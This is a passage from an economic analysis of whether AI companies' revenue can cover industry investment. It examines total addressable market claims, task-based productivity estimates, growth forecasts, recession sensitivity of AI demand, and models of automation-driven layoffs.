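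Falling prices have so far let customers keep more of the value. According to figures that capefearadvisors quotes, the cost of renting an Nvidia H100 chip fell from about $8 an hour in early 2023 to $3.33 in late 2025, though the chips were as useful as before. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) cites Alex Brunicki of the venture capital firm Backed VC, who thinks cheap open-source models could also put pressure on the labs' share.

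### SpaceX's $26.5tn market

In the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, SpaceX put the total addressable market for its AI business, excluding China and Russia, at $26.5tn a year. Fortune (2026) breaks this down into $22.7tn for business applications, $2.4tn for AI infrastructure, $760bn for consumer subscriptions and $600bn for digital advertising. SpaceX's AI business had sales of $3.2bn in 2025.

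The figure is too large to be a plausible sales forecast. It is about a fifth of the 2030 GDP of the world outside China, and more than the $21tn by which that GDP will grow between 2026 and 2030. Customers would have to pay AI companies all of that growth and also cut their other spending.

Total addressable markets are not meant as forecasts, and this one also mixes two kinds of quantity. The newsletter capefearadvisors traces the $22.7tn to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and several other countries founded in 2020. The report estimates the size of the digital economy, meaning all activity that relies on digital technology or benefits greatly from it, including online shopping, banking and the entire telecommunications industry. A shop that sells a $50 coat online adds to the digital economy, but it will not pay $50 for the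 software it used to sell the coat.

The newsletter inferred this source from the matching number. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does list the report among its sources of market data and cautions investors not to give such data "undue weight".

Forecasts put the world's spending on business software in 2030 at $1.1–1.4tn, about a twentieth of the $22.7tn that SpaceX counts for AI applications. Using those forecasts instead lowers SpaceX's total to roughly $5tn. That is still too high, because companies that sell AI applications have to rent infrastructure, and adding the two markets counts some dollars twice.

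The smaller parts are also close to their upper limits. The newsletter reproduces the $760bn for subscriptions by assuming that 5.5 billion people, nearly everyone over the age of ten outside China and Russia, pay almost $12 a month. The $600bn for advertising is the size of the whole digital advertising market in 2025. The newsletter comes close to the $2.4tn for infrastructure by holding chip rental prices at their 2025 level until 2030. If the price fell to $1.75 an hour, its calculation would give $1.24tn.

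Anthropic is preparing to tell investors that its market is worth more than $30tn a year, Nolan reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. The estimate covers all the work AI models could do, so it measures wages rather than software budgets. It has the same flaw as Uber's 2019 claim of a $6tn market, which counted every mile people travelled by car or public transport.

Anthropic's reported sales target is much smaller, at close to $200bn a year by the end of the decade. That would be three times its run rate in July 2026 and about 0.5% of US GDP in 2030, which passes the test easily.

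The $30tn is more useful as a starting point for estimating the capture share. If AI did a tenth of that work and its sellers charged a quarter of what people cost, they would receive $750bn a year. For revenue to reach $2.4–3.0tn by 2030 at that price, AI would have to do 32–40% of the work.

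## How much growth AI can add by 2031

The share of the required revenue that can come from new output depends on how much AI raises growth. Economists usually estimate AI's effect on growth by starting with the tasks people do at work.

### Adding up the tasks

Suppose that drafting contracts accounts for 2% of a country's output, and AI cuts the cost by 30%. The country can produce the same contracts and have resources worth 0.6% of output left over for other things. Adding up such savings across all tasks gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP):

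rise in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

This is a version of a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It works well for small changes but less well for large ones, because large savings change prices and what people buy.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, used the formula that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He combined one study's estimate that AI could affect about 20% of American job tasks with another's that automation would be profitable for 23% of those tasks, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Businesses gained about 14% on average from using AI on a task, he wrote in Fortune (2024). Multiplying 4.6% by that gain gives a rise in TFP of about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.06% a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the corresponding rise in GDP at 1.1–1.6%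 over the decade.

Those inputs describe the AI of 2023 and early 2024, and the 23% came from research on computer vision, not language models. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. The formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it omits new products and faster research. Acemoglu has not raised his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that it was about 0.55% over the next decade as of June 2026.

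### What newer inputs change

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from AI use in 2026. They distinguish the tasks AI can help with from the share of that work people actually do with AI. They then multiply by labour's share of income, 60%, because the tasks are ones workers do. They work with the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer.

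By their estimate, AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and people used it for about 10% of the work in those tasks. Where they used it, the gain was 0.30–0.45 in logarithms, or 35–57% more output for the same cost. Multiplying the four numbers gives a rise in TFP of 0.25–0.4%, so AI would already have delivered roughly half of what Acemoglu expects in ten years. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and the 10% is a judgement based on business surveys.

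For 2030 they describe three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
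| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total by 2030. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms buy more equipment to do the automated work. In the substantial scenario, the GDP gain is 8.3%, which requires the country's capital stock to be 13.8% larger than without AI. The gain would be 6.4% if investors were slow to supply the money, and 10% if they supplied any amount at an unchanged return.

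Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so current data cannot show which one the economy is in. The method is also least suited to the extreme scenario, which requires AI to apply to half of all tasks, with high adoption and very large gains, within four years.

Other estimates made with the task method fall between these extremes. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain in TFP at 0.5–1.3 percentage points a year, and economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put it at 0.25–0.6 points. *AI Economics* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.7–1.8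 points a year based on Anthropic's own usage data. The estimates differ mainly because of their inputs, above all how many tasks AI will take on and how soon.

### What the statistics show

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its pace during the boom of 1995–2004 (Syverson, 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that growth had averaged 2.1% a year since late 2019.

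Early estimates of productivity growth in 2025 differed widely. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at 2.7% and took this as a sign that AI's benefits had begun to arrive, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put it at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas changed his mind and concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI gains were starting to show.

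Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, as *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes. He is ahead by Furman's figure, but he could win without AI being the cause, because much of the faster growth came before many firms used AI.

Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment or when firms work their staff and machines harder. TFP adjusted for how hard staff and machines are worked is closer to what the task formula measures. It grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The same gap opened in the mid-1990s, as Fortune (2026) points out, and a productivity boom followed. One year of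 weak TFP growth is therefore poor evidence against later gains, but it is some evidence against large gains so far.

Industry data allow a more direct test, because some industries use AI much more than others. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth. But a small set of industries produced most of the national pickup in productivity growth since late 2022, and AI adoption explained little of that pickup.

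Furman thinks that AI may have added about 0.5% to productivity in total since 2019, close to the 0.25–0.4% that the task formula gives with mid-2026 inputs. A 0.5% gain would be worth about $160bn a year to the American economy, much less than the roughly $500bn a year that the AI industry earns worldwide on the broadest count. Much of today's AI revenue must therefore come from other budgets, foreign customers and investors' money. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large", and separated them from the boost to demand from building data centres.

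### What companies report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

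The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reducing employment by 0.7%. These are three-year totals, so the productivity gain is just under half a percentage point a year. If output across the whole American economy rose by as much as they forecast, AI would add about $0.3tn a year by the end of 2028. That is less than the $474bn a year that Goldman says the 2026 and 2027 capex needs, though firms could also pay for AI out of the wages they save.

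Executives may overestimate or underestimate AI's effect. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, who saw larger gains than their firms' own figures showed, probably because better or new products take time to bring in sales. Baslandze and colleagues also found that most firms make only shallow use of AI, largely through subscriptions, and invest little in equipment of their own.

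Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the question and the sample. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to US Census Bureau data (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*). Firms that use AI employ about 32% of workers, a higher share because large firms are more likely to use it. Furman told Yicai that only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, most have hardly started, and some have become less productive because they are paying staff to experiment.

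### What GDP may miss

Official statistics could understate what AI produces. GDP counts a law firm's AI assistant only through the advice the firm sells, and free chatbots add almost nothing to GDP even if people find them useful. Statisticians should also record more output when an assistant improves greatly at the same price, but their methods were not designed for improvement this fast.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, tried to measure AI as if it were a separate country that sells services to the rest of the United States. They used the electricity consumption of AI data centres to work out how many hours each type of chip must have run, then multiplied those hours by rental prices. This gave $219bn of computing in 2025, up from $37bn in 2023. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute.

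One estimate puts "AI GDP" at about $250bn in 2025, up about 145% in a year. It assumes that half of the computing trained models, which it counts as investment, and half served customers. It values the services at one and a half times the cost of the computing behind them, then subtracts the cost of power and staff.

Then they adjusted for quality. The price of a given amount of text from a model of fixed ability had been falling by about 97% a year. But models' answers were getting about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by 94% a year, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. After this adjustment, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year in 2024 and 2025.

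If all of that improvement had passed into final goods and services, it would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound, and the true figure is probably far lower, because a law firm that gets 16 times as much analysis for its $100 does not give its clients 16 times as much advice. They accept earlier findings that statisticians missed some of the internet's value, but too little to explain weak productivity growth. They do not claim that the error for AI is large yet, but they expect it to matter more if AI starts to replace workers instead of helping them.

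The missing output matters less to investors than to economists, because customers who get 16 times as much for the same price don't bring in any more revenue. The 145% growth is therefore the better guide to whether AI can pay for itself.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of growth forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was real US growth of about 2.5% a year over the five years to 2030.

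Most official forecasts are slightly lower. The IMF, the OECD, the US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve forecast growth of 1.9% to 2.1% a year for roughly the same period, while the White House budget office forecasts 2.8%. The economists also expected TFP to grow by 1.2% a year, compared with the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 0.8%.

The economists' combined forecasts were widely spread, from 0.7% growth at the 10th percentile to 4.6% at the 90th. When Karger and colleagues asked them to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median rose to 3.3%, with a range of 1.2% to 6.4%. AI experts forecast 3.7%.

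The economists gave this rapid scenario a probability of 14%. They answered before most of 2026's advances in AI, so they might now put it higher. But even if rapid progress were certain, their median forecast would be only 3.3%. They expected firms to take years to adopt the technology, as happened with electricity and computers, and also cited an ageing population and shortages of power and chips.

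Furman is a little more optimistic than the median economist. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. If the labour force grows by 0.3% a year, as Korinek and colleagues assume, GDP would grow by about 2.8%.

### How fast firms can change

The economists are cautious because they think organisations change slowly. In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defended a version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, which make up much of office work.

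In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company, and it measures what models can do rather than how customers use them.

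Both can be right, and the task formula shows what would follow. The table combines two levels of ability with two levels of adoption, using the inputs from Korinek and colleagues.

| Rise in TFP by 2030 | People use AI for 10% of the work it can help with | They use it for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities stay as they were in mid-2026 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| AI's abilities reach the extreme scenario | 2.4% | 14% |

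Very capable AI without wider adoption adds slightly less than the substantial scenario, and rapid adoption of today's AI adds even less. A gain above 10% requires both very capable AI and rapid adoption, so faster progress in the labs would not be enough to produce the growth that the heads of AI companies forecast.

AI could also speed up research throughout the economy, but Korinek and colleagues find that this matters little by 2030. In their model, research budgets grow with GDP, new ideas get harder to find, and the gains take decades to build up. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. They call this a lower bound because the model leaves out the feedback METR describes, in which AI improves AI. The model also leaves out robots, so physical work gains nothing in it.

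### The growth each view needs

The previous section used a US GDP of $38.2tn in 2030, based on real growth of about 2% a year. The table shows how much larger the economy would be that year at other growth rates.

| Average real growth, 2026–2030 | Extra output in 2030 | Who expects roughly this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | none | Official forecasters |
| 2.5% | $0.8tn | The median economist |
| 3.3% | $2.0tn | The median economist, if AI progress is rapid |
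| 4% | $3.1tn | Moll and Imas, at the low end; close to the substantial scenario |
| 5% | $4.7tn | Moll and Imas, at the high end |

Suppose that Americans pay half of the $2.4–3.0tn a year in additional revenue, that all of their payments come from new output, and that AI sellers keep half of the value they create. AI would then have to add $2.4–3.0tn to the American economy by 2030, which would require growth of about 3.5–4% a year. At 2.5%, Americans' payments of $1.2–1.5tn would exceed all the extra output. The sceptics are therefore right about the full spending plan if growth stays near the median forecast, unless most of the money comes from wages and other budgets. Even with another year, growth of 2.5% until 2031 would add only about $1.0tn.

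Goldman's narrower claim requires much less growth. On the same assumptions, $474bn a year requires growth of about 2.3%, within the range most economists expect.

In the moderate scenario for the productivity boom, growth would have to be about 3.3% a year for the whole 5% gain to arrive between 2026 and 2030. In the next scenario up, where the gain is 20%, growth would have to be nearly 7% a year. Both rates would be lower if the full gains didn't arrive until the early 2030s.

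Of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, the substantial one is the mildest in which the American economy could plausibly support the full plan. In it, income from capital is 18.9% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The increase is about $2.9tn a year, close to the required revenue, but it goes to the owners of every kind of capital, so AI companies would receive only part of it. Workers' total income rises by just 1.4%, so households that buy AI would have little more to spend.

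## What a recession would do to demand for AI

The growth rates in the previous section are averages over several years, and a recession could interrupt any of that growth. Since 2000, the United States has had recessions in 2001, from late 2007 to mid-2009, and in early 2020. Another before 2031 would hurt AI sellers through lower spending by businesses, advertisers, households and start-ups.

### Four groups of customers

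Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026) puts worldwide AI spending at $340bn in 2025, less than 4% of business spending on technology. That small share would help AI sellers in a recession. A firm that spends $100 on technology, $4 of it on AI, could cut the total to $92 and still raise its AI spending by half, to $6, by cutting everything else by about 10%. If AI already took $20 of the $100, raising AI spending by half within the same $92 budget would mean cutting everything else by more than a fifth.

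Small firms would probably cut AI spending first. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2010) describes how large companies could still sell bonds in 2009 while small businesses, which depended on banks, struggled to get credit.

Advertising matters mainly for Alphabet and Meta. In 2009 Google's revenue still grew by about 9%, because advertisers were moving their money from newspapers and television to the internet. Most of that move is now over. In 2022, when the economy was growing, Meta's revenue fell by 1%, and Google's advertising revenue in the last quarter was about 4% lower than a year earlier. Advertising profits also pay for AI, and Bernstein and Cummings point out that Google's can largely cover the cost of its AI lab, chips and data centres.

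No recession has happened since households began paying for AI subscriptions, so the evidence is indirect. Netflix's subscriber count grew about 30% in 2009 although Americans were spending less overall, probably because Netflix was cheaper than other entertainment. AI subscriptions could grow for the same reason if people used them in place of a tutor or an accountant. But most AI companies also offer a free version, so a subscriber who loses a job can stop paying without giving up the service.

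Start-ups and AI labs are the customers most exposed to a change of mood among investors. Many of them pay with investors' money, so they could cut back sharply even in a mild recession. Briefly's *Ruh Roh. Analysts sense a chill in enterprise AI demand* reports that analysts at RBC Capital Markets attributed most of the AI demand at the big technology companies to model training, deployment and firms built around AI, and much less to traditional companies. In May 2026 John-David Lovelock of the research firm Gartner (2026) also said that technology companies and hyperscalers had driven most AI spending so far.

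### Technology spending in past slumps

Mark Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compiled the most detailed American figures for 2001 and 2002 in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. They cover business investment in computers, communications equipment and software. *IT Spending To Rebound In 2010* (2010), by the research firm Forrester, estimates the fall in American spending in 2009. Gartner's worldwide totals also include phone and internet bills, which made up more than half of spending in 2009.

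| | Technology spending | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2001 | −16.6% | +0.1% |
| US, 2002 | +0.2% | +2.9% |
| World, 2001 | −2.1% | about +2% |
| US, 2009 | −8.2% | −2.6% |
| World, 2009 | −4.6% (Gartner) or −8.9% (Forrester) | about −1% |
| World, 2020 | −3.2% | about −3% |

The first two rows compare the end of each year with the end of the year before. Technology spending is not adjusted for price changes, so it reflects the money sellers received. After adjusting for price changes, the American fall in 2001 was smaller, at 10.7%, because computers and other equipment had become cheaper.

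The largest fall in investment came when GDP barely fell. Doms compared investment with the predictions of a Federal Reserve model based on the cost of equipment and the state of the economy. The model predicted that investment would grow by 7.9% in 2001, but it fell by 7.8% on the data available at the time. Doms thinks this was partly because phone companies and dot-com businesses had expected too much. Spending on communications equipment fell by 21.1% in 2001 and by another 9.8% in 2002, when spending on computers was already growing again.

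In *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, Jonathan McCarthy of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that the phone companies usually invested about 18% of the value of their capital each year, but almost 33% in 2000. The higher rate made sense only if they expected real profits to grow by 9–10% a year, compared with 3.5% before. Sceptics think the hyperscalers are making a similar mistake, and the phone companies' mistake became clear without a recession.

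In 2009 technology spending fell after the recession had begun, and in the United States it fell about three times as much as GDP. domain-b's *Worldwide IT spending to grow 4.6 per cent in 2010* (2010) gives Gartner's breakdown of the worldwide fall: 13.9% for computer hardware, 3.5% for services and 2.1% for software. Companies can put off buying a new machine for a year more easily than they can stop using their payroll software. Exchange rates caused part of the worldwide fall, which was only 1.4% without them, according to TahawulTech (2010).

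Most businesses buy AI as software or a service, while the hyperscalers buy the hardware to provide it. A recession like the one in 2009 could therefore hurt chipmakers severely but the labs only mildly.

In 2020 companies cut spending early in the pandemic and then bought technology so that staff could work from home. Gartner (2021) expected technology spending to grow 6.2% in 2021. Amazon's cloud sales grew by about 30% in 2020 despite the recession.

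Growth in cloud computing slowed in 2022 and 2023 without a recession. American real GDP grew by 2–3% in each year. Between early 2022 and mid-2023, growth fell from 37% to 12% at AWS, from 46% to 26% at Azure, and from 44% to 28% at Google Cloud. Interest rates had risen sharply, start-ups were raising much less money, and many companies had bought more computing during the pandemic than they needed. Cloud customers mostly pay for what they use, so they could cut their bills within weeks, and customers of most AI services can do the same.

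### The accelerator effect

Cloud sales never fell in 2023, but a slowdown in sales growth can be enough to cut investment. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

Suppose a cloud company has data centres worth 100, and a quarter of them wear out each year. If demand grows by 50%, the company needs data centres worth 150 at the end of the year. It has to invest 75, made up of 25 for replacement and 50 for expansion.

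The next year demand grows by only 10%, so the company needs 165. It now has to replace a quarter of 150, which is 37.5, but it needs only 15 for expansion. Its investment is 52.5, or 30% less than the year before, although it has more customers than ever. In general:

investment = capital at the start of the year × (rate of wear + growth in demand)

| Growth in demand in the second year | Investment | Change from the first year's 75 |
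|---|---|---|
| 50% | 112.5 | +50% |
| 25% | 75 | none |
| 10% | 52.5 | −30% |
| 0% | 37.5 | −50% |
| −10% | 22.5 | −70% |

Demand has to grow by 25% in the second year to keep investment level. A 10% fall in demand cuts investment by 70%, so a recession would hurt chipmakers and builders much more than the cloud companies' customers.

The 2001 bust fits this pattern quite well. McCarthy reports that the American stock of equipment and software grew by almost 7% a year from 1998 to 2000 and by almost 4% in 2001. If 15% of the stock wears out each year, the formula implies that investment should have fallen by about 8% in 2001. It fell by 8.8%. Suppliers were in a slump even though companies had more equipment at the end of the year than at the start.

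The hyperscalers had a milder version in 2023. AWS's sales rose by 13% that year, but Amazon's capex fell from $64bn to $53bn. This is weaker evidence because Amazon had also built too many warehouses during the pandemic.

A shortage of capacity can delay the effect. Suppose the company in the example had capacity of 150 at the end of the first year, but customers wanted 170. If demand then grew by 10% in the second year, to 187, the company would have to invest 74.5, almost the same as before. Its investment would fall to about 65 only in the third year. The large cloud companies said in October 2026 that they were still short of capacity, so their capex could stay high for a while after demand had begun to slow.

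### Whether firms would buy more AI to save labour

Some people expect a recession to raise demand for AI, because firms that need to cut costs would replace staff with it. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional account of an AI-driven slump, gives the example of a company that cuts jobs, reducing its annual spending on staff from $100m to $70m, and raises its spending on AI from $5m to $20m. Its AI bill quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105m to $90m.

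Earlier recessions give this argument some support. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly 90% of American job losses in routine occupations since the mid-1980s came within a year of a recession. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn studied job adverts after the 2007–09 recession and found that employers in harder-hit cities asked for more skills and kept doing so after the economy recovered. The firms that raised their requirements also tended to invest more. Both studies suggest that firms use recessions to reorganise work, but neither shows that firms increased their total spending on technology in the worst year, and the figures for 2009 show that they cut it.

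*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) explains why weak sales could lead a firm to use more AI. A firm has to pay its staff whether or not clients come, but it pays for AI mostly when it has work to do. Suppose a law firm with a full team pays $600 in wages and spends 10 cents of every dollar of sales on AI. With half the team, it would pay $300 in wages and spend 40 cents of every dollar of sales on AI. The half team would cost less in total if sales were below $1,000.

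| Law firm's sales | Profit with the full team | Profit with half the team | AI bill under the more profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $390 | $360 | $110 |
| $900 | $210 | $240 | $360 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a fall in sales of less than a fifth could more than triple a firm's AI bill. This happens only once. After the firm has cut its team, its AI bill is 40% of sales, so each further fall in sales lowers the bill.

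AI spending in the United States seems to have held up in late 2025 while other spending was weak. Edwards (2026) reports in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* that investment in computers and communications equipment grew by 61% in the fourth quarter, while investment in other equipment fell by 17%. These are annual rates, so within the quarter, investment in computers and communications equipment rose by about 13% and investment in other equipment fell by 4–5%.

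But most of the money came from technology companies building data centres. A factory owner who postponed buying a new machine did not necessarily buy AI in its place. There was also no recession at the time. The figures show that hyperscalers will keep building when other companies hold back, but they are little help in predicting what the hyperscalers' customers would do in a recession.

### Companies cutting their AI bills in 2026

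Business customers usually pay for AI by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. In early 2026 many technology companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as they could, which people in the industry called tokenmaxxing. By the summer the bills had become a problem. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said that large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (ABC News, *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending*, 2026). A charge of $200 a month for each of 20,000 software developers comes to $48m a year, which most managers had not budgeted for.

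Meta, Uber and AT&T responded by limiting how much AI their staff could use, and Amazon dropped a leaderboard that ranked employees by AI use (Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*). Uber's limit was $1,500 a month per employee (Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Apple cut the AI allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day in October, and AT&T cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending each query to the cheapest suitable model (Blake (2026), in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*).

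Most of these limits slow the growth of AI spending without reversing it. An Apple engineer who spent the full $200 allowed each working day would still use about $50,000 of AI a year. The large cloud companies' sales also grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AT&T's change is worse for the labs, because it gets the same work done for less than half the price.

The American economy was growing quickly when companies made these cuts. In a recession they would have more reason to check their AI bills, and they already know how to reduce them. The cuts also weaken the argument that firms would turn to AI to save on wages, because AI saves money only if it costs less than the staff it replaces. Landymore mentions an Nvidia executive whose research team spent more on AI than on pay. That case is extreme, but many of the companies that set limits did so because they could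 not see enough extra output to justify the cost.

### When customers' customers lose their jobs

If firms replaced many workers with AI, they could weaken the economy that AI sellers depend on. CitriniResearch describes a scenario in which companies lay off staff and spend some of the savings on AI. The people they lay off spend less, so other companies sell less and turn to AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs. By June 2028 in this scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%.

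In CitriniResearch's scenario, AI companies do well for most of the period because every firm's AI budget grows while its total costs fall. The hyperscalers are still spending $150–200bn a quarter on data centres, though the four largest had actually already passed $210bn in the third quarter of 2026. CitriniResearch says the scenario is not a prediction and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published the most detailed reply. It makes three main points:

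- If output rises, somebody must be buying it. Lower costs either reduce prices, which lets people buy more, or raise profits, which owners can spend or invest.
- Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than exists. As demand for computing rose, so would its price, until AI cost more than people for some tasks.
- Governments would probably respond to mass unemployment by spending more or cutting taxes.

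The first point is right as accounting, but it rules out only rising output without buyers, not a recession, in which output and spending fall together. The second is stronger because computing is already scarce, though new data centres will ease the shortage. Citadel Securities also pointed out that unemployment was 4.28% and job adverts for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. According to *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026), other economists objected that productivity booms have usually raised growth.

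Two formal models support part of the loop. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might automate too much even if they all see the danger. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the same work for $30. The worker finds new income to replace 30% of the lost pay and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automated saves $70 and loses only $3.50 of sales, while its rivals lose the other $31.50.

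Each further task is harder to automate, so a firm stops when the cost of fitting AI into the next task equals the gain. A firm acting alone stops when that cost reaches $66.50, but if the ten firms could agree on a common policy, they would stop at $35. Acting separately, they automate nearly twice as much as would be best for their own profits, and the ratio approaches exactly two as the number of firms grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation would solve the problem, but a universal basic income would not.

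Banerjee and Wang reach a different result because in their model a firm's best choice depends on what others do. If all firms keep their teams, wages support enough local spending to make the teams worthwhile. If all firms automate, spending falls and no firm can afford to rebuild its team alone. The outcome can depend on what firms expect. But their model describes a region that buys AI from outside, so its AI spending leaves the local economy. The effect would be weaker across the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are there and much of that money would stay in the country.

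Neither model estimates how large the effect would be, and neither includes a central bank that could cut interest rates. The figures in the section on the size of the economy allow a rough estimate. If half of the required revenue came out of American wages, workers would lose $1.2–1.5tn a year by 2030. If they would have spent 90 cents of each dollar, and the people who receive the money spend or invest 40 cents, demand would be $0.6–0.75tn lower, or 1.6–2% of GDP. That is a little less than the fall in American GDP in 2009, but it would take four years to build up, and interest rate cuts could offset much of it.

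Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment by only 0.7% over three years. If they are right, the loop would be weak. It would matter most if AI sellers came close to the revenue they need.

### How much revenue a recession would cost

The AI industry has to grow by at least 50% a year from 2026 to 2030 to reach the revenue in Williams's comparison. An ordinary fall in GDP is small compared with that growth. The table starts from AI revenue of $500bn in 2026 and applies slowdowns as large as past ones.

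| Slowdown | AI revenue in 2030 | Yearly growth needed afterwards to reach $2.5tn by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5tn | 50% |
| 10 points off growth for one year, a little more than the fall in US technology spending in 2009 | $2.4tn | 53% |
| 33 points off growth for one year, the swing in US technology investment in 2001 | $2.0tn | 63% |
| Growth falls by two-thirds for two years, similar to AWS in 2022–23 | $1.5tn | 92% |

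A repeat of 2009 would make little difference, because AI sellers would lose only a few months of growth. A repeat of 2001 or 2022–23 would make the target very hard to reach. Those slowdowns happened because customers had bought too much or expected too much, not because GDP fell sharply. AI revenue is therefore more sensitive to what customers think of AI than to the state of the economy.

Goldman's smaller requirement leaves more room for a slowdown. At their current growth rate, the three large clouds' sales would exceed the $1.00tn they need from 2028 to 2030 by about a third. If sales stayed flat for a year and then resumed that growth, the total would be about $0.9tn, slightly too little. A delay would also cost the clouds more than the lost sales, because their chips would keep ageing.

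A recession could reduce the companies' cash flow by more than it reduced their AI sales. Alphabet and Meta earned about $490bn from advertising in 2025. If that fell by 10% and their costs stayed the same, their pre-tax profit would fall by $49bn a year. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $62bn in the year to September 2026. The companies would have to borrow more or build less, when lenders would probably be more cautious.

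## How far the economy already rests on AI spending

A downturn could also start inside the AI industry. If the hyperscalers stopped building data centres or their share prices collapsed, Americans would earn and spend less, and AI sellers would lose some of that spending. The damage would depend on how much of the economy's output comes from the build-out. Estimates of the build-out's share of US growth in 2025 range from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths.

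### What $100 of data centre spending adds to GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending on finished goods and services:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

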